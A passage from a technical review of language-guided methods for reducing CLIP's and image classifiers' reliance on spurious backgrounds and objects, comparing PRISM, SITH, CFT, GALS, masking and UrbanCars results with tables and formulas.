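PRISM assumes that CLIP makes similar mistakes on text and images. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by generating sentences about bird species in various places and classifying the sentence embeddings as if they were image embeddings.

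| Group | Images | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 87.6% | 33.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3% | 41.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 59.8% | 96.8% |

(The paper defines its group codes in a different order, but only this assignment fits the published average for the sentences and other measurements of CLIP on the images.)

The sentences show a stronger background bias than the images. A mismatched background lowers accuracy by 67 points for landbirds and 55 for waterbirds in text, compared with 11 and 22 in images. The images also show a general CLIP bias towards "landbird" that the sentences lack, so the worst group differs between the two. A matrix trained on the sentences can weaken the background signal in both text and image embeddings, but the sentences contain no direct information about the bias towards "landbird".

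### Removing concepts found inside the model

One can also look for features that CLIP already has and then decide which to remove, instead of starting from a list. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* does this with the image embeddings of a dataset. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the 50 directions that account for most of the variation, then rotates them so that each image depends strongly on only a few. For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, some of the resulting concepts correspond to kinds of bird and others to kinds of scenery.

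The method identifies spurious concepts by comparing each concept with sentences that combine a bird and a background. If the best-matching sentences share a background but name different birds, the method treats the concept as spurious and sets its coefficient to zero in every image. This raises worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gives only 39.0% on the worst group, so almost all of the improvement there comes from removing the spurious concepts, not from discarding the other dimensions.

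The choice of sentences relies on knowledge of the spurious attribute. On CelebA, the method targets eyeglasses instead of gender, and removing the matching concepts raises the worst-group score by 0.9 points. On camera-trap photographs, accuracy rises from 6.2% to 18.8%, but the mean accuracy per class is 0.6%, about what guessing among 182 classes would give. The edited model may be choosing a common class more often.

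*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) introduces SITH, a method that edits the model's weights without using any images. SITH examines the attention heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14. Each head has a matrix that determines what information it copies from the image patches into the final embedding. SVD splits this matrix into 64 directions, and SITH describes each direction with a few matching words, such as "ocean beach" and "surf culture". A language model picks out the descriptions about backgrounds, and SITH sets the strengths of those directions to zero.

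| Version of CLIP ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed (SITH) | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the choice of directions matters. An earlier method that removes whole heads specializing in scenery already achieves most of the gain, and the finer selection adds 2.6 points. PRISM scores higher with the same type of encoder, but the two methods start from different pretrained weights and zero-shot scores.

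The language model's task is easier here than in PRISM because it sorts descriptions of features that exist in the network rather than generating them. It can still miss a feature if the words matched to it describe it badly, and Gentile and colleagues found that some directions have no clear meaning in words.

### When the list omits the cue that matters

Waterbirds is an unusually easy test of a language model's guesses, because the class names "waterbird" and "landbird" already contain the two backgrounds. The example in Molahasani and colleagues' prompt, pandas with bamboo and camels with deserts, also points towards habitats. A cue specific to one dataset, such as a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, rarely appears in general text, so a language model that sees only class names is unlikely to name it.

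In the two-dimensional example, suppose the list contains lighting and image quality but not water. If the directions for lighting and image quality are orthogonal to both axes, the orthogonal projection leaves the waterbird on land at −0.08, so it is still misclassified. If either direction overlaps with the bird axis, the projection removes part of the core feature and can perform worse than zero-shot classification.

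PRISM's learned matrix, *P*, also risks amplifying the habitat feature. The sentences would vary in lighting and class, but would never vary habitat independently of the bird. Because the class texts differ along both the bird axis and the water axis, *P* could push the classes apart by stretching either one, and the loss does not favor the bird axis.

StarFT depends less on a complete list. Its published example backgrounds include forests and beaches but no lake or open sea, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose. Kim and colleagues argue that wrong entries do little harm because the model can still learn from everything else, and their result with random words supports this. The same result suggests that a missing entry does little harm because the entries contribute little.

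Molahasani and colleagues compared five language models on CelebA, where the class names give no hint that gender is the spurious attribute.

| Source of the descriptions | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| o1 | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 86.9% |

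With two of the five language models, PRISM leaves worst-group accuracy below its zero-shot level, by 13.9 points with Llama 3.2. The paper attributes such differences to the capability of the language model, although o1 does worse than GPT-4o mini. It doesn't compare the five lists, so it is unclear whether the weaker ones left out gender or included something essential to hair colour. Llama 3.2 also has the highest average accuracy in the table, so a user without group labels who chose the language model by average accuracy would pick the one with the lowest worst-group accuracy, whether the worst group is blond men or another.

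## Training the model to look at the object's regions

Removing a direction from an embedding affects the whole image at once. Words can also specify which regions of an image a network should rely on, and training can then push it to do so. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) names parts of each object, finds them in the training images and fine-tunes the network until the regions that matter most to its prediction lie on those parts. The method, CFT, builds on *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022), which used outlines of whole objects instead of parts.

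### From a class name to a mask

CFT prepares its masks in three steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o mini lists features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. Grounded-SAM, which outlines whatever a text names in an image, looks for each feature in 30 images of the class. CFT drops features that turn up in fewer than 15% of them. This leaves 1,852 features for 500 classes, or just under four per class.
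3. Grounded-SAM outlines the remaining features in each training image. The mask *S* is 1 wherever at least one feature lies and 0 everywhere else.

A second filter requires the outlined regions to overlap enough with the object, but every feature that passed the first filter also passed this one.

The mask can include scenery, which Elisha and colleagues consider an advantage because water can help a model recognize a duck. On Waterbirds this would be harmful, because if the language model listed "water" for waterbirds, the mask would cover the spurious feature and training would strengthen the model's reliance on it. The first filter would not catch this mistake, because water appears in most photographs of waterbirds.

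### Relevance and the two alignment losses

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a vector, called a token, and updates the tokens layer by layer. To find out which patches a prediction came from, CFT uses a method called AttnLRP, which starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it backwards through the network. Let Φⱼ be the relevance of token *j* in one layer and *A*ᵢⱼ the attention weight that connects it to token *i* in the layer before. The rule for attention is

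$$
\Phi_i^{(\ell-1)}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ij}\,\Phi_j^{(\ell)}}{\sum_k A_{kj}+\epsilon}
$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a token with relevance 0.6 draws on a patch of the bird with weight 0.2 and on a patch of trees with weight 0.1, the bird patch receives 0.4 and the tree patch 0.2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. At the first layer, every patch has a relevance, which CFT expresses on a scale from 0 to 1, and all pixels in a patch share its value.

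Two losses compare this map with the mask. The first raises relevance inside the mask, and the second lowers it outside:

$$
L_{\text{in}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p,\qquad
L_{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\notin S}\log(1-\Phi_p)
$$

Here |*S*| and |*S̄*| are the numbers of positions inside and outside the mask. CFT adds the two losses, with a weight of 0.5 on the foreground loss and 1.2 on the background loss. Suppose the patches on a gull each have a relevance of 0.3 and the patches on the trees around it each have 0.4. The weighted sum is 1.21. If training changes these values to 0.6 and 0.1, the sum falls to 0.38.

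The loss outside the mask appears to matter more than the loss inside it. When Chefer and colleagues trained the base-size ViT without their version of the outside loss, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks misclassified, fell from 24.1% to 19.1%. Accuracy stayed at 24.1% when they removed the inside loss instead.

### Keeping the classifier's predictions

A relevance map shows where the score for a class comes from, but not whether that score is higher than the scores for other classes. A network that looked only at the bird and confused every species with another could have a perfect map. With the alignment losses alone, nothing would stop training from moving towards such a network. CFT therefore adds a third loss, which is small when the network is confident in its own top prediction:

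$$
L_{\text{cls}}=-\log\max_c\,p_c(I),\qquad L=0.8\,(0.5\,L_{\text{in}}+1.2\,L_{\text{out}})+0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}
$$

where *p*_c(*I*) is the probability that the network gives to class *c* for image *I*. Elisha and colleagues describe this term as keeping the outputs consistent with the original model, but the formula refers to the network's current prediction. If an image's prediction changes during training, the term rewards the new class. It also rewards confidence in predictions that were wrong from the start. StarFT's restraint, by contrast, compares the network with a frozen copy.

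Both papers warn of a severe loss of accuracy without the third term, but their own measurements show a milder effect. Without it, the ViT-B model trained with CFT drops from 82.6% to 79.8% on ImageNet. In Chefer and colleagues' experiments, ViT-B drops from 80.3% to 77.8%, while DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size with different pretraining, rises from 80.5% to 81.0%. The very low learning rates probably kept the networks from drifting further. The term matters more on ImageNet-A, where ViT-B loses about 6 points without it in both papers.

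### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Elisha and colleagues tested three vision transformers (ViT-B, DINOv2 and DeiT-III) and one convolutional network (ConvNeXt V2). All four are image classifiers with a fixed list of ImageNet classes, not CLIP-style models. Only the tools that make the masks use language.

Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. Filtering the features took 30 images per class, or 15,000 in all, but no manual outlines. The table compares CFT with the same training on whole-object outlines. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and SI-Score shows objects that have been artificially moved, rotated or resized.

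| Test images | ViT-B, original | ViT-B, object masks | ViT-B, CFT | DINOv2, original | DINOv2, object masks | DINOv2, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 83.2% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Artistic renditions | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
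| Sketches | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| SI-Score, location | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% | 34.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 47.7% | 48.2% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 57.1% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

Outside ordinary ImageNet images, the gains are largest on ImageNet-A and smallest on sketches, which often have no background. Most of the improvement comes from using any mask at all. On ImageNet-A, object masks alone account for 8 of the 10 points ViT-B gains. Naming the parts makes the clearest difference on ordinary ImageNet images, where object masks lower accuracy and CFT slightly raises it.

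Even this small advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures for CFT are inconsistent. In the experiment that removes one loss at a time, the complete method gives ViT-B 24.1% on ImageNet-A, the same as object masks in the table above. In the main results, ViT-B reaches 54.3% on ObjectNet instead of 42.3%, a difference far larger than the reported variation between random seeds. All four networks in the main results also score within half a percentage point of each other on each of ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and artistic renditions, although their ImageNet accuracies range from 81% to 87%.

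The experiment on the losses also resembles one that Chefer and colleagues published in 2022. For ViT-B trained with all losses and with all but the third, 12 of the 18 scores agree with theirs to within 0.1 points. Separate training runs with different masks, losses and relevance methods would not normally agree so closely, so this experiment is weak independent confirmation. The direction of the effect has better support, because Chefer and colleagues trained seven transformers with object masks and gained on average 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet. Automatically generated masks worked about as well as human outlines.

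CFT's benefit also seems to extend beyond the classes in its training set. On ImageNet-A, the four models gained an average of 7.3 points on the classes they had trained on and 8.0 on the others. This suggests that fine-tuning changes how the networks use backgrounds in general.

Relevance maps overlap more with the objects after CFT, but CFT optimizes those maps directly, so the increase mainly confirms that the optimization worked. By contrast, AIoU gave Yang and colleagues some independent evidence because they used it only to check their models. The benchmark results for CFT don't include worst-group accuracy, so its effect on groups such as waterbirds on land is unknown.

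### CLIP as a guide for another classifier

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, did test a related idea on Waterbirds. Their method, GALS, uses CLIP to tell an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier where to look. For each training image, CLIP produces GradCAM heat maps for "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and GALS averages them into a map *A* with values between 0 and 1. Training then penalizes the classifier if changing pixels outside the highlighted area would change its output:

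$$
L=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\lambda\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial x_i}\odot(1-A_i)\right\rVert_1\right]
$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for image *x*ᵢ with class *y*ᵢ. The derivative measures how sensitive the output *ŷ*ᵢ is to each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies it by 1 − *A*ᵢ at that pixel. After training, the classifier runs without CLIP.

Petryk and colleagues used the standard Waterbirds training set and a version in which every background matches its bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over ten runs.

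| Training | 95% of backgrounds match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% ± 2.2 | 34.3% ± 7.3 |
| Classes weighted equally | 73.7% ± 2.0 | 34.8% ± 6.7 |
| GALS | 76.5% ± 2.4 | 56.7% ± 3.9 |

The gain is modest when the training data includes some minority images and large when it includes none. Without minority images, the labels alone give the model no reason to rely on the bird rather than the background, so the word "bird" is needed to direct it to the bird. Zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder scores only 43.5% on the worst group, so CLIP can help another network find the bird even though it often gets the kind of bird wrong.

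Petryk and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They kept the fully matched training images but used prompts such as "a photo of a landscape" and tested whether the classifier recognized the background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% with ordinary training to 80.2%. The prompt can therefore determine which task the model learns from the same images and labels.

GALS still benefited from using validation images with mismatched backgrounds to choose λ. It also inherits CLIP's errors, so if the heat map misses the bird, the penalty falls on the bird's own pixels.

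### When CLIP's patch scores mislead

A simpler approach would compare each image patch directly with the text and keep the best matches. Zawish and Davy (2026) argue in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* that this would keep the background on some datasets. They studied CLIP models that process only half of an image's patches to save computation, without further training.

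Their masking method sorts the 256 patches of an image into three clusters and treats one as the object. It paints the rest of the image black and runs CLIP again on half of the patches. To predict whether this will help, they compare each patch with a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird" and compute the spurious inversion metric, or SIM:

$$
\text{SIM}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar s_{\text{background}}(g)-\bar s_{\text{object}}(g)\right)
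$$

Here *s̄* is the mean similarity between the prompt and the patches in a region, and *G* is the number of groups. A positive SIM means that the background matches the text better than the object does. Zawish and Davy found this in all four groups of Waterbirds and the reverse on CelebA. They suggest that birds vary a lot in appearance while their habitats look more alike, so pretraining associates the text more strongly with the habitat.

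Their rule is to mask if SIM is positive and otherwise use FastV, which drops the patches that receive little attention inside the network. These are worst-group accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Dataset | SIM | All patches, no mask | Masking | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +0.044 | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| UrbanCars | +0.051 | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| MetaShift | +0.025 | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
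| CelebA | −0.019 | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.021 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |
| Oxford Pets | −0.024 | 52.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Caltech101 | −0.019 | 22.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-D | −0.016 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Masking helps on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where scenery misleads the model, but hurts on CelebA and most of the other datasets. Zawish and Davy count seven correct predictions out of eight for the rule, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.035. One of the seven is ImageNet-D, where every score is zero, and excluding it raises the probability to 0.063. Across six CLIP models, the rule chose the better method in 31 of 48 cases, and it was wrong on MetaShift every time. Following the rule gives a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 51.1% for always using FastV.

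A more basic problem with the diagnostic is that the same image can give a positive or negative SIM, depending on what the researcher expects. Zawish and Davy treat the cluster with the lower text similarity as the object if they expect the spurious attribute to be in the background, and they reverse this rule for datasets such as CelebA. Suppose an image has three equally large clusters with similarities of 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26. Under the Waterbirds rule, the object has 0.20 and the background averages 0.245, so SIM is +0.045. Under the CelebA rule, the object has 0.26 and the background averages 0.215, so SIM is −0.045.

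The published signs of SIM fit this explanation. SIM is positive for all six models on the three datasets where the researchers expected masking to help, and negative for all six on the other five. The diagnostic may therefore mostly reflect the researchers' expectations, which were wrong for MetaShift. Using an independent outline of the bird, which the Caltech-UCSD dataset provides, would settle whether the background really scores higher.

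Other results in the study suggest that it does on Waterbirds. Keeping the half of the patches with the highest text similarity lowers worst-group accuracy from 50.8% to 18.5%, and this test doesn't depend on the rule for choosing the object. But doing so hurts on seven of the eight datasets, so high text similarity may be a poor guide to the object in general, perhaps because CLIP's training matches the text with the whole image rather than single patches. If so, the reversed rule could have blacked out the object on some datasets, which would help explain the drop from 87.5% to 26.3% on ImageNet-9.

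CFT avoids this difficulty because a separate model outlines the parts. GALS does use CLIP, but its heat maps measure how regions contribute to the similarity of the whole image.

### Cues beside the object and cues on it

A mask can suppress the trees behind a gull because the trees and the gull occupy different pixels. On CelebA, gender shows in the face, so a mask around the person keeps the gender cues along with the hair.

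Suppose that, for a blond man, the hair adds 1.0 to the score for "blond", the face subtracts 1.2 and the wall behind him subtracts 0.1. The total is −0.3, so the model classifies him as not blond. Outlining the whole person removes the wall but raises the total only to −0.2. Naming the hair as the part to keep could in principle correct the error, because a mask around the hair alone would leave a score of 1.0. None of these studies tests such a mask on CelebA, and hair length and style would still partly indicate gender.

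Masking hurt performance on CelebA, and filling the masked area with black may be the main reason. When Zawish and Davy used the mask to drop half of the patches but left the pixels unchanged, worst-group accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as with FastV. Filling the masked area with a grey version of the image instead of black raised accuracy slightly above the unmasked baseline. If the mask cuts off some of the hair, a black fill makes blond hair look dark, while a grey version leaves it light.

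Petryk and colleagues give an example in which even a finer mask would fail. If race is the spurious attribute for a classifier that estimates people's ages, age and race both show in the same skin and facial features, so no region contains one without the other.

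## Two spurious cues at once in UrbanCars

Waterbirds has only one spurious attribute, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a model that stops relying on the background starts relying on something else. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to test this. Every image shows a car in the centre, a smaller object to its right and a scene behind them. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. The scene and the object are both spurious cues. Urban scenes include alleys and petrol stations, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country scenes are forest, field and desert roads, and country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

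Two classes, two kinds of scene and two kinds of object make eight groups. In training, the scene fits the car in 95% of images and so does the object, independently of each other. The appendix to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 4,000 training images per class, which divide as follows:

| Scene | Object | Share of class | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the car | Fits the car | 90.25% | 3,610 |
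| Misleads | Fits the car | 4.75% | 190 |
| Fits the car | Misleads | 4.75% | 190 |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 10 |

The test set has 500 images and no such correlations, so each group has about 62 images. When a group's accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is over 6 percentage points.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images in which both cues mislead, so Li and colleagues added a measure for each cue. They subtract the adjusted average accuracy from the accuracy on images where only that cue misleads:

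$$
\text{scene gap}=\text{acc}(\text{only the scene misleads})-\text{adjusted average}
$$

The object gap is defined the same way, and a third gap covers images where both cues mislead. For a ResNet-50 trained by ERM, the adjusted average is 97.6% and the three gaps are −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 points. Accuracy is therefore 28.4% when both cues mislead, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues then trained models with several methods, using group labels for both cues or for only one. The table shows accuracies calculated from the gaps they reported. Subsampling cuts every labelled group to the size of the smallest.

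| Training | Labels for | Both fit | Only scene misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | scene | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 97.5% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | both | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling | scene | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | object | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
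| Subsampling | both | 71.4% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Group DRO with scene labels gains 9.5 points when the scene is misleading but loses 17.3 when the object is. With object labels, the pattern reverses. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole and conclude that suppressing one cue amplifies reliance on the other. Using labels for both cues avoids the problem but leaves subsampling with only 80 training images, which explains its low accuracy everywhere.

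However, accuracy on images where both cues mislead rises in every row. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen without the model relying more on the remaining cue. In Alavi's linear model, the car adds a fixed amount to the score for the correct class. Each cue also adds a fixed amount, or subtracts it if the cue misleads. Suppose the car contributes 2 and the scene and object 3 each. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

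| Cues in use | Both fit | Only scene misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and object | 8 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Object only | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the scene turns the third column from right to wrong because the scene had been offsetting the misleading object, which still counts for 3. Alavi proves that in this model, suppressing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of individual groups.

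Subsampling with scene labels fits this pattern closely. Its accuracy is about 94% when the object matches the car's label and about 56% when it doesn't, regardless of the scene. The network has apparently stopped using the scene, and the wider object gap may only show how much it had always depended on the object.

Having two spurious cues also makes it harder for methods to infer groups from mistakes. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), ERM's predictions agree with the scene in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures are about 71%. When Just Train Twice collects its mistakes after one epoch, the scene gap shrinks to −8.1 points but the object gap grows to −13.3. When it collects them after two epochs, the object gap shrinks to −5.3 but the scene gap grows to −23.3.

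Li and colleagues also tested general image augmentation, augmentation that uses outlines of the car, and last-layer retraining. All their UrbanCars experiments used ResNet-50, and none used CLIP or language. They tested CLIP only on ImageNet and altered versions of it. One version adds a watermark to every image, because many training photographs of cartons have one. The watermark raised the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 on cartons by 12 points.

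Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, also requires someone to specify both cues, but as image edits instead of words. It swaps in scenes and objects from the other class and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another small classifier estimates which edit a test image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The three gaps shrink to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 points, with an adjusted average of 96.7%. With a frozen feature extractor, the gap for two misleading cues is still −43.3 points.

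### 194 models without training

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) did test CLIP-type models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They ran zero-shot classification on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars with 194 public models from the OpenCLIP repository. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, belong to 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

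The words "urban" and "country" describe the scene as well as the class, so Sarridis and colleagues left them out of the prompts. They used "a photo of a [type] car", with "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. These types fit the classes imperfectly. Many country cars are SUVs or minivans, which none of the six prompts describes well, and the published class list includes an Aston Martin convertible among the country cars. Some errors may therefore be unrelated to the surroundings.

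The audit uses Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 to 1. The table shows how each property of a model correlates with ImageNet accuracy and with worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets.

| Property | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
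| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy is 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars, so a model's ImageNet score is a poor guide to whether it resists both cues.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the decline from left to right to the growing complexity of the bias. But CelebA contains photographs of faces while UrbanCars contains composite street scenes, so the type of image could also contribute to the decline. Testing a version of UrbanCars with only one misleading cue would separate the effect of the number of cues from that of the type of image.

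The near-zero correlation for parameter count also depends on the prompts. When Sarridis and colleagues used the 80 ImageNet templates on all three datasets, the correlation on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for parameter count and from 0.41 to 0.49 for data size. Their main table marks a correlation of 0.19, for image resolution, as statistically significant. Parameter count is still a weaker predictor than data size, but calling it irrelevant would be too strong.

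### Does a larger model do worse?

A correlation across 194 models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of everything else that differs between them. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models with the same family, training data, resolution and patch size, and compared every pair within each set. In these 26 comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group.

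The UrbanCars average hides enormous variation. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with changes from −48 to +35 points. Here are five of the 11 sets, with sizes increasing from left to right:

| Models | Resolution | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 (B, L, giant) | 256 pixels | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| SigLIP2 (B, L, giant) | 384 pixels | 78.4%, 38.4%, 73.6% |
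| CLIP on LAION-2B (L, H, g, bigG) | 224 pixels | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA on DataComp-1B (L, H, bigG) | 224 pixels | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| CLIP on MetaCLIP2 data (H, bigG) | 378 pixels | 76.8%, 31.2% |

SigLIP and SigLIP2 are Google's counterparts to CLIP, and CLIPA is a version of CLIP that takes less compute to train. The nine comparisons between SigLIP or SigLIP2 models average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. The reported drop therefore comes entirely from those two families. Because they share a training dataset, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of model size in general.

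Sampling error cannot explain the largest swings. The scores of individual models are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests groups of 125 images and a standard error of about 4.5 points. (Eight groups of that size would need 1,000 test images, twice the number given in the appendix by Li and colleagues.) A more likely cause is a change in how strongly a model is biased towards one class regardless of the image, as with CLIP on Waterbirds. Such a change is barely visible in ImageNet and CelebA scores. In the first SigLIP2 set, ImageNet accuracy rises steadily from 79.3% to 84.5%, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA stays within about a point.

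Other figures in the audit support this explanation. When Sarridis and colleagues grouped the test images only by which cues mislead, model size had these correlations with accuracy:

| Test images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues fit | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Scene misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

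Larger models tend to do better in all four rows, though their advantage shrinks as the cues conflict with the class. Each row appears to combine both kinds of car, so a bias towards one class partly cancels out. This doesn't happen in worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the eight groups. Publishing accuracy for all eight groups would show whether larger models depend more on the surroundings or merely favour one class.

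### Data size and curation

Data size keeps its correlation better than model size does, but the 194 models cover only about two dozen data sizes. Some of the smallest datasets also yield models that barely work. Models trained on 13 million unfiltered pairs average 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Above a billion pairs, more data does not reliably help. Models trained on unfiltered CommonPool average 62.0% with 1 billion pairs and 60.8% with 12.8 billion.

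Sarridis and colleagues put more emphasis on data quality. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B average 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. They describe CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered and attribute the roughly 25-point gap to curation alone.

Their own figures do not support that. The DFNDR-2B models seem to be largely the MobileCLIP2 family, small networks that average 80.1%, whereas the CommonCrawl models in the matched sets are standard CLIP transformers. The training signal also differs, because DFNDR-2B adds "reinforcement", extra training information produced by other models, to the filtering used for DFN-2B. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is also curated, average only 62.8%, so about 16 of the 25 points are a difference between two curated datasets.

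Comparisons within one architecture make the gap look different again. These are the audit's UrbanCars scores for base-size CLIP networks with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches:

| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% |

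CommonCrawl-2.5B is among the best datasets here and beats the curated DataComp-1B by almost 10 points with ViT-B/16. Its low overall average must come mainly from the larger networks trained on it. In the ViT-B/32 column, each of the three datasets with at least a billion pairs beats all three with 400 million. This is better evidence for an effect of data size than the overall correlation is.

DataComp and CommonPool allow a more direct test of curation, because DataComp consists of filtered subsets of CommonPool. At the 1-billion scale, models trained on the filtered data average 23 points more on ImageNet and 28 more on CelebA's worst group. On UrbanCars, both sets of models average 62.0%. The architectures may differ here as well, but this result shows no benefit from ordinary filtering against two cues.

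The audit covers only public models of at most 3.6 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence about larger or proprietary ones. It also tests only zero-shot use, and training can change the ranking, as contrastive adapters did on Waterbirds.

### Naming both cues

Several recent papers name more than one cue and report tests on UrbanCars. *MAVias* (2024) treats over a hundred tags as irrelevant to urban cars. The list includes "alley", "crosswalk" and "hydrant", but also "headlight" and "hood", which are parts of a car. A longer list is more likely to contain the cues that matter, but also more likely to contain core features.

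One version of Alavi's method, PEEL, generates its own list of possible spurious cues. It captions images that the model gets wrong and images that it classifies confidently, and a language model suggests cues based on the differences. PEEL then edits each suspected cue in the images and retrains on the edited images if the edit changes the model's score. Alavi reports that PEEL beats methods with group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when it has a library of the exact edits behind each benchmark. The library makes the task much easier, since PEEL only has to pick the right edits from it. With edits from an image generator, PEEL improves on ERM on five of six benchmarks but does worse than with the exact edits.

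In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested language-guided methods on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings. They ran PRISM and PRISM-mini first with a language model's suggestions and then with descriptions of the two actual cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy for both the usual comparison to class prompts and a linear classifier trained on the transformed embeddings.

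| Method | Class prompts | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, language model's list | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, both cues named | 30.7% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini, language model's list | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| PRISM-mini, both cues named | 9.7% | 21.0% |

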